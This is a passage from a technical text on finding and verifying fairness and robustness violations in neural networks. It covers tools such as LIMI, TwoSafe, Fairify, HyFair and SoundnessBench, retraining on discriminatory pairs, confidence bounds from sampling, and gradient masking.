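LIMI uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One part of a GAN, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an artificial record, while a second part learns to tell artificial records from real ones. Training them against each other makes the artificial records more realistic. The list of random numbers is called a latent vector, written z. LIMI searches among latent vectors instead of changing a person's features directly:

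1. Draw a million latent vectors, generate a person from each, and run the model under test on all of them.
2. Keep the people for whom the model's confidence is above 0.7, balance the two decisions, and fit a flat boundary w·z + b = 0 that separates their latent vectors. Scale w to length 1.
3. Move each z straight to the boundary, to z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w.
4. Add two more candidates, z₀ + λw and z₀ − λw, because the model's real boundary is probably curved. The default is λ = 0.3.
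5. Generate the three people and try other protected values for each. Record the first person whose decision changes.

For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and z = (3, 1). Then w·z + b = 1.6, so z₀ = (3 − 0.96, 1 − 1.28) = (2.04, −0.28). The other two candidates are (2.22, −0.04) and (1.86, −0.52). Computing all three takes a few multiplications, whereas a gradient search may need many steps to reach the boundary.

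In one hour on the Census Income network, with gender as the protected attribute, LIMI found 86,065 discriminatory inputs, compared with 40,877 for ExpGA and 11,540 for ADF. Setting λ = 0, which makes LIMI's three candidates coincide, reduced its count to 38,974. Replacing LIMI's boundary with a random one had a larger effect, cutting the average count over the three protected attributes of Census Income from 56,637 to 8,418.

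To measure naturalness, Xiao and colleagues compare what each tool finds with the original data. Their score averages how closely the two match in the distribution of each feature and in the relationships between pairs of features. LIMI scored between 80% and 83% on every combination of dataset and protected attribute, while the six other tools scored between 41% and 74%. The gradient methods did better than the other black-box tools.

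This score has two problems. First, it covers only the first person of each pair. LIMI changes the protected attribute after generating that person, so the counterpart may still be a female husband. Second, the score is higher when the people found resemble the whole population, but the people affected by real violations need not resemble it. In the credit model, every violation has u between 4.5 and 5, so a complete and correct list of the affected applicants would match the population badly on u.

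LIMI also works on photographs, where it changes gender by moving z to the other side of a second boundary. In an hour, it found about 5,000 discriminatory images in 50,000 tests of a network that detects smiles. Moving z may also change other parts of the face, perhaps even the smile, so these pairs meet the input condition only approximately.

There are strong reasons not to require that pairs be natural. Individual fairness, like global robustness, covers every valid input, however unnatural. A GAN is also trained only on past data, and next year's applicants may be different. A tester who cares only about realistic applicants should write that restriction into the input condition before the search, because discarding unrealistic pairs afterwards weakens the property without recording the change.

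### Retraining on the pairs

Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on data that included a random 5% of the discriminatory inputs ADF had found. They then measured the share of discriminatory inputs in a large random sample. For gender on Census Income, the share fell from 3.14% to 1.65%, and for age on the German credit data, it fell from 27.93% to 12.05%. Over six combinations of dataset and attribute, the average reduction was 57.2%. Retraining with the inputs Aequitas had found gave an average reduction of 45.1%. ADF had found about 25 times as many inputs as Aequitas, but this brought only a modest benefit.

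ADF did less well in later tests. When Xiao and colleagues retrained their own networks on the pairs ADF found, the share of violations in random samples fell by only about 5% to 17% in six combinations of dataset and attribute. Retraining on the pairs LIMI found reduced it by 46% on average, which suggests that natural examples are more useful for repair.

Huang and colleagues tested whether retraining removes every violation. They started from a Census Income network with a sampled share of 9.33% and compared three retrained versions:

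| Network | Sampled share | PyFair found a violating pair | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.33% | Yes | 8.5 |
| Retrained with ADF | 2.61% | Yes | 6.8 |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients updated every five steps | 1.00% | Yes | 4.4 |
| Retrained with EIDIG, gradients never updated | 1.24% | Yes | 6.1 |

Retraining therefore made violations rarer but did not make the networks fair. Sampling was enough to show this without PyFair's long searches. Each sampled share came from 10,000 checks, so even 1.00% means that about 100 checks produced a violating pair.

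Retraining can also make a network worse. Akash and colleagues retrained one Census Income network on the inputs ExpGA found, and the number of discriminatory inputs rose from 20,481 to 24,652. Another network ended with an F1 score of 0.00 whether it was retrained on ExpGA's inputs or LIMI's, meaning it recognised practically none of the high earners. Its accuracy was still 76%, because about 76% of the people in the data are not high earners. The number of discriminatory inputs roughly halved with ExpGA's inputs and fell by 70% with LIMI's, so a developer who checked only that number and accuracy could have thought the repair had succeeded.

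For text, Zhang and colleagues generated violations of the original network from separate test data and found that retraining removed 60.2% of them. This measure does not count new violations that retraining may have introduced on other inputs. A developer should therefore also run a new search on the retrained network, preferably with a different tool, and measure the share of violating pairs in a fresh sample.

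Remi offers an alternative that leaves the network unchanged. It uses its rules to detect applicants in unfair regions and sends them to a human reviewer. In the hiring program, this reduced the number of discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent the reviewer 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated fairly.

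## Combining search with sound verifiers

Global robustness requires that a network's outputs differ by at most δ for any two inputs within ε of each other. D is the largest output difference over all such pairs. Every valid pair that a search finds gives a lower bound on D, and a sound relational verifier gives an upper bound, because it computes a set of outputs that includes every real one. The property is violated if the lower bound exceeds δ, and it holds if the upper bound is at most δ. Otherwise, the property is undecided.

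In the credit model with p = 0, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the pair u = 9 and u = 9.2 gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the largest change in output. The version with two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), returns a − b. If s changes by at most 0.2, so does each neuron. A verifier that bounds the two changes separately must allow for an increase of 0.2 in a and a simultaneous decrease of 0.2 in b. Its upper bound is therefore 0.4, which leaves open whether the property holds for δ = 0.3. More searching cannot help, because 0.2 is already the true maximum. The verifier can close the gap by treating each combination of active neurons as a separate case. The output equals s in every case, so the upper bound falls to 0.2 and the property holds.

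### What the bounds leave open on a real network

The same picture applies to confidence thresholds. Among all close pairs with different labels, let C be the highest value that the lower of the two confidences reaches. The symmetric property holds at a threshold τ exactly when C is at most τ. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports results for HAR, a network that recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings. With ε = 0.01, which is 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe gave these answers for the symmetric property:

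| Threshold τ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Counterexample | 11.32 seconds |
| 0.7 | Timeout | 2 hours |
| 0.8 | Timeout | 2 hours |
| 0.9 | Proof | 10.75 seconds |
| 0.99 | Proof | 7.24 seconds |

C is therefore above 0.6 and at most 0.9. The pair found at 0.6 may narrow this range. If its lower confidence is 0.72, for example, it also refutes the property at 0.7, where TwoSafe ran for two hours without an answer.

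TwoSafe ran out of memory on the asymmetric property at 0.6, and the paper calls the result inconclusive. But two close inputs with different labels and confidences above 60% also violate this property, so the pair shows that the property does not hold. A tester should check every confirmed pair against all the properties under test.

### Attacking before proving

Running a search first makes sense because a proof attempt cannot succeed if the property is violated. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) tested 25 networks for individual fairness. A constraint solver given the complete networks and 30 hours for each decided only one. The paper's own tool later found violations in 22 of the 25, so the solver had spent most of its time on networks for which no proof of fairness was possible.

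A search can also check that a proof does not hold trivially. If no input reaches 99% confidence, the network trivially satisfies any property that applies only at or above that confidence. TwoSafe runs the network at the centre of each set of inputs it examines to see whether the required confidence occurs. This worked on every benchmark except ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network. A search that maximises the confidence of a single input would be more thorough.

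### Using a found value to discard branches

When its first upper bound is too high, a verifier can split the problem into branches and bound each one separately. Suppose that three branches have upper bounds of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.18 on the output difference. If the verifier has to compute the value of D, a known pair with a difference of 0.2 lets it discard the third branch, because no pair there can have a difference above 0.18. A known pair with a difference of 0.05 would not rule out any branch. VHAGaR's attack gives the solver a high lower bound on D at the start so that it can discard branches in this way.

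The values found by search are less useful when the question is only whether D exceeds a fixed δ, because the verifier can discard every branch whose bound is at most δ regardless of what the search has found. With δ = 0.3, it discards the second and third branches, and the pair with a difference of 0.2 doesn't help it discard any others. Search helps only if it finds a pair whose difference exceeds δ, which answers the question and ends the verification.

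Athavale and colleagues use binary search to look for the lowest confidence threshold that they can prove. If a violating pair's lower confidence is 0.72, neither property needs to be tested below 0.72. Timeouts are a problem for binary search because they do not show which half of the range to try next. High thresholds are usually easier to prove, since fewer inputs reach them. On ACAS Xu with ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property at 0.99 in 182 seconds and at 0.7 in 6,742 seconds, but timed out at 0.6. It is therefore safer to start the proofs at the highest useful threshold and work down, while the search for violating pairs raises the lower bound.

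### Running a verifier's candidate on the real network

TwoSafe has no separate search, but its proof attempts produce candidate pairs. It describes all valid pairs at once by giving the two inputs one shared variable and one variable each. For the credit model with u from 0 to 10 and ε = 0.2, the inputs are

u = 5 + 4.9a + 0.1b and u′ = 5 + 4.9a + 0.1c,

where a, b and c now stand for numbers between −1 and 1. The shared variable a moves both inputs together, while b and c move them apart by at most 0.2. Every valid pair has this form, and every choice of a, b and c gives a valid pair. Such a set, a centre plus multiples of bounded variables, is called a zonotope.

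TwoSafe then proceeds as follows:

1. Pass the two inputs and their difference through the network layer by layer. Matrix multiplications are exact. A ReLU that may be either active or inactive adds a new variable for the approximation error.
2. For each ordered pair of different classes, ask a linear solver whether the first run can choose one class and the second run the other with enough confidence. HAR has six classes, which makes 30 such questions.
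3. If no class pair has a solution, the current set contains no violation.
4. If there is a solution, convert it to two concrete inputs and run the network on them. A genuine violation ends the verification.
5. Otherwise, split the range of one variable in half and repeat the analysis on each half.

TwoSafe splits the variables a, b and c rather than the inputs. Splitting the inputs at u = 5 and requiring both inputs in a pair to lie on the same side would exclude the pair u = 4.9 and u = 5.1. In the credit model with p = 0, the decision changes at u = 5.

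Candidates can be spurious because of the added error variables and because of how TwoSafe encodes confidence. It requires the chosen class to lead every other class by ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 0.41 for τ = 0.6. This lead guarantees a confidence of τ only when there are two classes, as with VHAGaR's leads.

The baseline in the TwoSafe experiments, an earlier method by Athavale and colleagues, approximates confidence more coarsely. Its error grows with the number of classes and can reach 0.40 for five, so an input with 50% confidence could be treated as having 90%. On LHC, a five-class network for identifying particles at CERN, the baseline reported violations of both properties at every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, each in less than three seconds, but all were spurious. At a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property in 0.7 seconds, but at 0.6 and 0.7 it timed out on both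 properties. Those cases remain unresolved because pairs other than the ones the baseline reported may violate the properties.

The tester can still use a spurious pair by computing its violation margin on the real network and starting a short search from that pair. The pair may be a better seed than a random one because the verifier's approximation has already flagged it as suspicious. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* lists counterexample search as future work.

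### SABRE and the choice of what to split

SABRE, the verifier of Fukuda and colleagues, also runs each candidate on the real network and splits the problem if the candidate is spurious. It splits on the difference between one neuron's inputs in the two runs. In one branch, the input is at least as large in the first run as in the second, and in the other, it is at most as large. To choose a neuron, SABRE estimates how much each split would tighten the final bound.

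Fukuda and colleagues ran SABRE on 817 problems. RaVeN, an existing verifier that does not use splitting, solved 115 of them. SABRE solved another 204, which left 498 unsolved. For the image networks, each problem covered only a small box around one image, in which no pixel could change by more than 12/256, so a proof does not apply to all images.

On ACAS Xu, splitting on differences worked much better than splitting on individual neurons. SABRE, which splits on differences, solved 67 additional problems, while two versions that split on individual neurons solved 12 and 9. The choice of neuron also mattered, since a version that chose at random solved only 44. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on ε. With ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each of the other versions solved 16, but with ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and the others solved 4 each.

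The two-neuron credit model shows a limit of splitting on differences. If s rises by at most 0.2 from the first run to the second, the first neuron may rise by up to 0.2 and the second may fall by up to 0.2, so the upper bound remains 0.4. Lowering it to 0.2 requires information about which neurons are active in each run. Fukuda and colleagues accept that SABRE is incomplete for this reason. If the upper bound stops falling, a tester should try a verifier that splits individual neurons before continuing to split on differences.

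### How Fairify finds and rules out unfair pairs

Fairify gives its question to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The query describes two copies of the network with equal unprotected features, different protected values and scores on opposite sides of zero:

(y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0).

Any solution to the query is a violating pair. However, the strict inequalities exclude scores of exactly zero, so the query would miss the credit model's violation at u = 5. To match the deployed decision rule, a tester should make one inequality on each side of the "or" non-strict.

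Fairify takes three steps to reduce the number of on-off combinations of neurons that the solver has to consider:

1. **Partition the inputs.** Divide features with many values into intervals, and treat each combination of intervals as a separate problem. This gave 510 parts for the bank data, 201 for German credit and 16,000 for Census Income.
2. **Remove neurons that are always off.** For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(50 − age) is always 0 in a part that covers ages 80 to 89. Fairify computes bounds for each neuron and asks the solver about those that the bounds do not settle. Removing a neuron that is always off does not change the output anywhere in the part.
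3. **Remove neurons that are almost always off.** If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, run the network on 1,000 random inputs, remove some of the neurons that never switched on, and try for another 100 seconds.

The third step is not sound for the original network, because a neuron that was off for 1,000 inputs may be on for another. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the smaller network instead, so that the proof applies to the network in use. If the developer keeps the original, a proof from this step doesn't apply to it, and the tester has to run the original on any pair the step produces to check for a violation.

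Partitioning can also miss pairs, because the published algorithm can divide the protected attribute. If age is protected and each part covers ten years, a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old never appear in the same part, so proofs for every part would still not establish fairness. The main bank experiment avoided this by allowing intervals of up to 100 years. It is safer to leave protected attributes undivided.

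Fairify decided 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, and three more when given an hour and smaller parts. It found violations in all 22. It did not prove any complete network fair, but it did prove many individual parts fair, and a later search can skip those parts. In the German credit network GC4, for example, 199 of the 201 parts were fair, so a search for more violations only needs to cover the two parts where Fairify found them.

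Testers should decode the input pairs a solver returns to check which feature differs. For example, Biswas and Rajan give two inputs for a Census Income network that supposedly differ only in race. The inputs differ in the ninth value, which is gender in the usual feature order, so the pair demonstrates discrimination by gender unless the tool stores the features in a different order.

### HyFair: a solver for the first pair, annealing for the worst

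A gradient search can get stuck where the output is flat, but a solver can work directly with the neurons' on and off states to find a pair beyond the flat region. HyFair (Akash et al.) uses a solver this way to supply seeds for a random search.

Like VHAGaR, HyFair encodes the two copies as a mixed-integer program, specifically a linear one (MILP). It writes the number entering each ReLU as x − r, where x is the positive part and r is the size of the negative part. For −0.2, x is 0 and r is 0.2. A binary variable forces at least one of x and r to be zero, so x equals the ReLU's output. The solver then looks for the largest difference between the two copies' outputs.

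Once HyFair has a pair, it searches for people who get as many distinct outcomes as possible when their protected values change, as DICE does. It divides the probability range into 20 intervals of width 0.05, runs the network on one person with different protected values, and counts the intervals that contain at least one output. A person whose count k is at least 2 is called k-discriminant. A verifier would need k + 1 copies of the network to prove that nobody exceeds a given k, so HyFair searches for a high k without proving that it is the maximum.

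The search uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. HyFair compares the current person with a candidate, which is usually the solver's current solution and sometimes a random record. It always accepts a candidate with the same or a higher k. If k falls by d, it accepts the candidate with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the temperature. With d = 2 and T = 2, this probability is 37%. When the search stops improving, HyFair calls the solver again for a new seed.

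Akash and colleagues tested 20 of Fairify's networks, averaging over ten runs. These are some of their results, where a dash means that Fairify found no pair:

| Network | Pairs found by Fairify | Pairs found by HyFair's solver | Seconds to first pair, Fairify | Seconds to first pair, HyFair | Highest k, solver alone | Highest k, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC2 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 75.2 | 2.7 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
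| AC4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 71.2 | 106.2 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| AC12 | 0 | 13.2 | – | 3.8 | 18.8 | 20.0 |
| BM5 | 13.8 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| BM8 | 0 | 1.6 | – | 63.7 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

HyFair's solver found more pairs than Fairify on 17 of the 20 networks, and on 13 networks it found its first pair in less than six seconds on average. The four-hour annealing search often raised k considerably, as on AC4, but on BM5 it did not match the solver's own result, so a tester should keep the better result of the two stages.

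The evidence that annealing itself helps is weak. Akash and colleagues also tried a random walk, which moves to a random neighbour regardless of k. Annealing reached a higher average maximum on six of the 18 networks they searched, but never by more than one outcome. The two methods tied on 11, and the random walk was slightly higher on one. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the solver's seeds and running the network many times.

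### Two certificates that conflict with counterexamples

Akash and colleagues left BM4 and BM7 out of the annealing experiment because HyFair had certified them as fair. The certification conflicts with violating pairs that other tools found. Even in HyFair's own results, Fairify found an average of 0.6 pairs in BM4 and 8.4 in BM7. Biswas and Rajan had already reported violations in one part of BM4 and 62 parts of BM7.

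Fairify's unsound pruning cannot explain the conflict, because it produced no answers for BM4 and at most four for BM7. At least 58 of BM7's 62 violated parts therefore come from networks that Fairify pruned soundly.

Akash and colleagues attribute HyFair's tolerance of 0.05 to Fairify, but Fairify's query has no tolerance and only checks whether the decisions differ. The lack of a tolerance could explain BM4, where the cases Fairify found had a k of 2, because two probabilities just either side of 0.5 fall into different intervals. It cannot explain BM7, where the first case found had an average k of 4. If a person's outcomes fall into four intervals, at least two full intervals lie between the lowest and highest outcomes, so these differ by more than 0.10.

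The published program compares the largest output of one copy of the network with the largest output of the other. Suppose a network with one output per class gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for one applicant, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other. The decisions differ, but the largest output is 0.6 both times, so the program computes a difference of 0. If the tool implements this formula literally, it can miss clear violations in networks with two outputs. Networks with a single output do not have this problem.

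HyFair stops its solver after 100 seconds, and it could easily have run out of time on BM4, which has 318 neurons and is the largest of the networks, and on BM7, which has 145. On three networks with 141, 145 and 221 neurons, it took an average of 64, 74 and 106 seconds to find its first pair. Akash and colleagues also describe their certification as "bounded to a time-out, and sensitive to seed selection", whereas a proof that covers all inputs cannot depend on the solver's starting seed.

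"Certified" here most likely means that the solver returned no pair within its limits, although an encoding error or a bug is also possible. If the published values of k are correct, BM7 violates individual fairness under both definitions. BM4 violates it under the decision rule, but we don't know whether any pair differs by more than 0.05. Neither network should count as proven fair.

### Dividing a time budget

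The experiments with TwoSafe suggest starting with short proof attempts. TwoSafe gave 28 answers across its four benchmarks, 23 of them in less than a minute. The other five, all for ACAS Xu, took between 146 and 6,914 seconds. A tester with eight hours could therefore follow the steps below. The times are a rule of thumb, and a large network may need longer first attempts.

1. **Before the clock starts:** Make sure that the search and the verifier use the same input condition, decision rule and tolerance. Give both a small network with a known violation, including a case exactly on the decision boundary.
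2. **First hour:** Run a gradient search and a black-box search in parallel. Confirm every find on the deployed network. Stop if one violation is enough, and otherwise save the largest violation margin.
3. **Next half hour:** Give the verifier about a minute for each threshold or part of the input space, starting with the highest thresholds. Discard the parts that it proves.
4. **Next half hour:** Run the real network on every candidate from the undecided parts. Start short searches from the candidates whose margins are closest to zero.
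5. **Remaining six hours:** Work in half-hour blocks. Continue the proof while its upper bound is falling. If the bound stalls, try another way of splitting, or search again if recent candidates came close to a violation. Pass each better find to the verifier if it is computing a maximum.
6. **At the end:** Report any confirmed pair, the best lower and upper bounds, and the parts that remain undecided. Record timeouts as "unknown".

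## What it means when no counterexample is found

A search that finds no violation leaves the property undecided, but some failed searches are stronger evidence that it holds than others. Two measures help to judge this evidence: the upper limit that random sampling gives on how common violations are, and the power of the search, which is the probability that it finds a violation if one exists.

### What independent draws establish

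Suppose that violating pairs make up a share q of some distribution of pairs. The chance that n independent draws all miss them is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 draws without a hit, the tester can state with 95% confidence that violations make up at most 0.3% of the distribution. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The exact formula is better for small samples. In the credit model, fifty draws of u that all miss give a limit of 5.8%, and the true share is 5%.

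With a limit of 0.3%, a bank with 200,000 applicants a year could still be treating 600 of them unfairly. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million draws, and no number of draws lowers it to zero. Random sampling therefore cannot establish that a property holds for every pair, unless the domain is small enough to test completely.

The rule requires independent draws from one stated distribution, which a guided search doesn't make. Suppose that a gradient search starts from 1,000 random applicants and takes ten steps from each without finding a violation. It has tested about 10,000 applicants, but the limit is not 3/10,000. The ten applicants on one path resemble each other, and the search has moved them towards the decision boundary, so they no longer follow the original distribution. Only the 1,000 starting points are independent. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of possible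 starting points lead this search to a violation. If the program also checks each starting point before moving it, as ADF does, the same limit applies to the share of applicants who are themselves discriminated against. (A tester would first have to replace ADF's clustered seeds with independent draws.)

The limit also fails if the developer reports only the samples without violations. When the true share is 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no violations. A developer who draws five such samples has a 23% chance of getting at least one without violations. Reusing a sample is worse, because if the developer retrains the network until it passes on the same 1,000 applicants, finding no violations among them no longer limits the share among other applicants.

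### A narrow violation in a small network

The following network approves an applicant when the score is above 0. As before, u runs from 0 to 10 and p is the protected attribute.

s(u, p) = 1 − 200 · [ReLU(u + 10p − 17) − 2·ReLU(u + 10p − 17.01) + ReLU(u + 10p − 17.02)]

When p = 0, the arguments of all three ReLUs are negative, so the score is always 1. When p = 1, the score is 1 − 2T(u), where T is a triangle that rises from 0 at u = 7 to 1 at u = 7.01 and falls back to 0 at u = 7.02. The model refuses applicants with p = 1 when T(u) is at least ½, which happens for u between 7.005 and 7.015, or 0.1% of the range.

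The violation margin is 2T(u) − 1. In the 99.8% of the range that lies outside the triangle, the margin is −1 and its gradient is zero. A gradient search can therefore move only if it starts inside the triangle. Every such start leads to a violation if the steps are small enough not to jump over the peak.

| Search | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that 1,000 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
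| Random draw of u, tested with both values of p | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| Gradient ascent from a random u | 0.2% | 0.14 |

More than a third of testers who draw 1,000 values of u would find no counterexample. Their upper limit of 0.3% on the share of counterexamples would be correct, since the true share is 0.1%, but the model still discriminates.

The limit can also mislead a bank whose applicants don't follow the uniform distribution. If 2% of them have u = 7.01, perhaps because a common combination of income and savings produces this value, then 2% of applicants fall in the violating interval, even though uniform sampling would rarely draw a value from it.

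A complete verifier can easily handle this network. With p = 1, the score consists of four straight pieces, and on the piece from 7 to 7.01 it is 1 − 200(u − 7), which reaches 0 at u = 7.005. If the triangle were a thousand times narrower, random draws would have almost no chance of success, but the verifier would have no more cases to check.

Sampling also misses violations in real networks. Concolic search found violating pairs in four bank networks for which sampling had estimated a bias of 0%, and VHAGaR found misclassified inputs with far higher confidence than sampling did.

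### Gradient masking

The flat region around the triangle is a simple case of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes this as the phenomenon in which a network's gradients are of no use for finding adversarial examples, even though these still exist. Some masking comes from deliberate defences. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists three kinds:

- layers without a useful derivative, such as one that compresses the image or reduces its number of colour levels
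- training that makes the gradients numerically vanish, as in defensive distillation
- changes to the shape of the loss in a small region around each data point

Masking can also be an accident of training, as Quan and colleagues suspect for the networks that developers had retrained to be fairer.

Sampling gradients at many points doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an input can move before its class can change. If the chosen class leads another by g, and this lead changes by at most L per unit of distance, the other class cannot overtake it within a distance of g/L. This is a guarantee when L is a proven limit on the slope, but CLEVER estimates L from gradients at random points within a radius R, using extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the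 largest ones. It never returns a distance above R.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the network masks its gradients, the estimate of L is too low, which makes the estimated distance too high. *On Extensions of CLEVER* replies that the score uses the outputs before the final squashing function, which avoids one source of vanishing gradients. It adds that when many points are sampled at random, some are likely to fall outside the masked region.

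The triangle network shows the limits of this reply. With p = 1, u = 5 and R = 5, the points cover the whole range. The score is 1 and its steepest slope is 200, so the guaranteed distance is 0.005. There is a 14% chance that all 1,000 random points land on flat parts. In that case, the estimated slope is 0 and CLEVER returns the full radius of 5, although the decision changes at a distance of 2.005. At least one point does usually land outside the masked region here, but with a triangle ten times narrower, all 1,000 would land on flat parts 82% of the time.

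Besides logging zero gradients, a tester can check for masking by running the search with no limit on the size of the change. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) summarises the usual advice for evaluating defences, which is that an attack must be faulty if it fails even without this limit. For global robustness, the tester can remove the limit by setting ε to the full width of the domain. Unless the output is nearly constant, some pair then violates the property, so a search that finds none is not working. Passing this check shows only that the search can find easy violations.

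### SoundnessBench

*SoundnessBench* contains test problems for verifiers in which the property is known to be violated but attacks find no counterexample. Without such problems, a false proof can go unnoticed. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proving every case in a benchmark of vision transformers. No participant could find a counterexample, and the proofs only later turned out to be unsound.

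The benchmark has 26 small networks with between 10 and 75 inputs each. For each network, the developers chose ten random input points and planted one counterexample near each, within ε in every coordinate, where ε was 0.2 or 0.5. They then trained the network with a loss that had two conflicting terms. One made the network misclassify the planted counterexamples. The other was for adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly.

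Two details of the training turned out to be essential for hiding the counterexamples:

- **A cap on the error.** The loss stopped rewarding a planted error once the wrong class led by 0.01, because clearer errors were easier for attacks to find. In tests on four settings, networks trained without the cap kept an average of at most 1.2 of their ten counterexamples hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it.
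- **A memory of earlier attacks.** Each round of training used the changes found in up to 300 recent rounds. With only the latest change, no counterexample stayed hidden.

The developers then attacked every network with PGD, using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. These attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples.

These counterexamples lie extremely close to the decision boundary. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026. A cube extending this far in every direction from a counterexample fills about 10⁻⁸² of the permitted region, which illustrates why random sampling has little chance of finding a counterexample in 25 dimensions. The misclassified region may be much larger than the cube, though, because 0.00026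 is only the distance to the region's nearest edge.

*SoundnessBench* exposed bugs that led verifiers to give wrong proofs. In one network that used average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" robustness around all nine inputs with hidden counterexamples. Both tools used a software library that assumed the averaging windows never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have fixed this. Marabou's 2023 version gave wrong proofs for two transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect the interaction with an external solver but haven't found the cause.

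A verifier that passes the benchmark may still have bugs. In one test, two verifiers were deliberately broken by shrinking the bounds they compute. On four networks, the bounds had to shrink by 26% to 50% before the benchmark caught a single wrong proof. When the verifiers were instead made to skip random branches on the same networks, they had to skip 38% to 45% of them before the benchmark caught one.

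### Hidden violations in the 2026 competition

The 2026 verification competition used a new set of problems inspired by *SoundnessBench*, with two networks and 60 cases. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
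| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD and then attempts a quick proof. Across the competition's regular track, it found 1,007 violations, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, found 1,182. On the problems with hidden counterexamples, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45. A search can therefore find many violations in one set of problems and none in another.

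Another participant, SobolBox, shows the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. It spreads test points evenly over the input region, improves the most promising ones and returns "holds" when the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image generators with 21 cases, SobolBox earned 190 points for finding 10 violations and returning "holds" in 9 cases. It also received two penalties of 150 points each, for a total of −110. The two best tools each found 12 violations, so the penalties were most likely for two cases where SobolBox missed the violation and returned "holds".

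### What carries over to pairs

All the planted counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* are single inputs, but they can be turned into violating pairs. Given a network h with a hidden counterexample, one can build a larger network with an additional protected input p. This network returns the decision of h when p = 1 and always returns the correct decision for the region when p = 0, because a large negative term can switch off the hidden neurons, as in the triangle network. Two inputs that differ only in p then get different decisions exactly where h is wrong. Finding such a pair is as hard as finding the original counterexample, so attacks that miss one will miss the other.

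The benchmark's success rates don't carry over to searches for relational violations in general. Each benchmark case confines the search to a small box around a given input, whereas a search for individual discrimination can try any applicant in the domain and may have many more violations to find. Hiding the benchmark's counterexamples also took special training, so a network trained in the usual way may have fewer hidden violations. It is unknown how often an ordinary network violates a relational property only in places that attacks miss.

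The competition's own relational benchmarks are not enough to answer this question. In the monotonicity benchmark, all 50 cases contain violations, and four of the five tools with results found a violation in each case. In a second relational benchmark built on the same collision-avoidance networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 cases and found violations in the other four. PyRAT proved 40 of those 46 cases and found none of the four violations, but four are too few to measure the power of a search.

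Finding a violating pair is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no fast search can always find one when it exists. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding monotonicity and counterfactual fairness for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so the same limit applies to these properties. These are worst-case results, and many networks may be easy to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant flaws that no efficient test can detect.

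### Measuring the power of a search

Zimmermann and colleagues measure whether an attack is strong enough by planting adversarial examples in the network under test. For each input x, their test works as follows:

1. Draw points well inside the permitted region around x, and other points on its edge.
2. Keep all layers of the network except the last, and train a new last layer that assigns the inner points to one class and the edge points to another.
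3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it does, every edge point is an adversarial example for x. If it doesn't, skip this input.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network, with its original settings.
5. Test about as many random points as the attack used, to see how hard the task was.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences against adversarial examples. For 11 of them, the developers' own attack failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. The developers had found few adversarial examples because their attacks were weak.

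A tester can adapt this to individual discrimination. The tester chooses a person and two values of a protected attribute for which the network makes the same decision, then retrains the last layer so that this pair gets different decisions while a large sample of other pairs still get equal ones. After running the modified network on the pair to confirm the violation, the tester starts the search with its usual seeds and budget, without using the pair's location. The power is the share of modified networks in which the search finds a violation. The tester should also run every violation found through the original network, because it may be a violation there too.

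Retraining the last layer can create many violations besides the planted one, which makes the task too easy. The tester should therefore estimate how common violations are in each modified network and report the power separately for common and rare ones. For triangles of different widths, the power of 1,000 attempts is:

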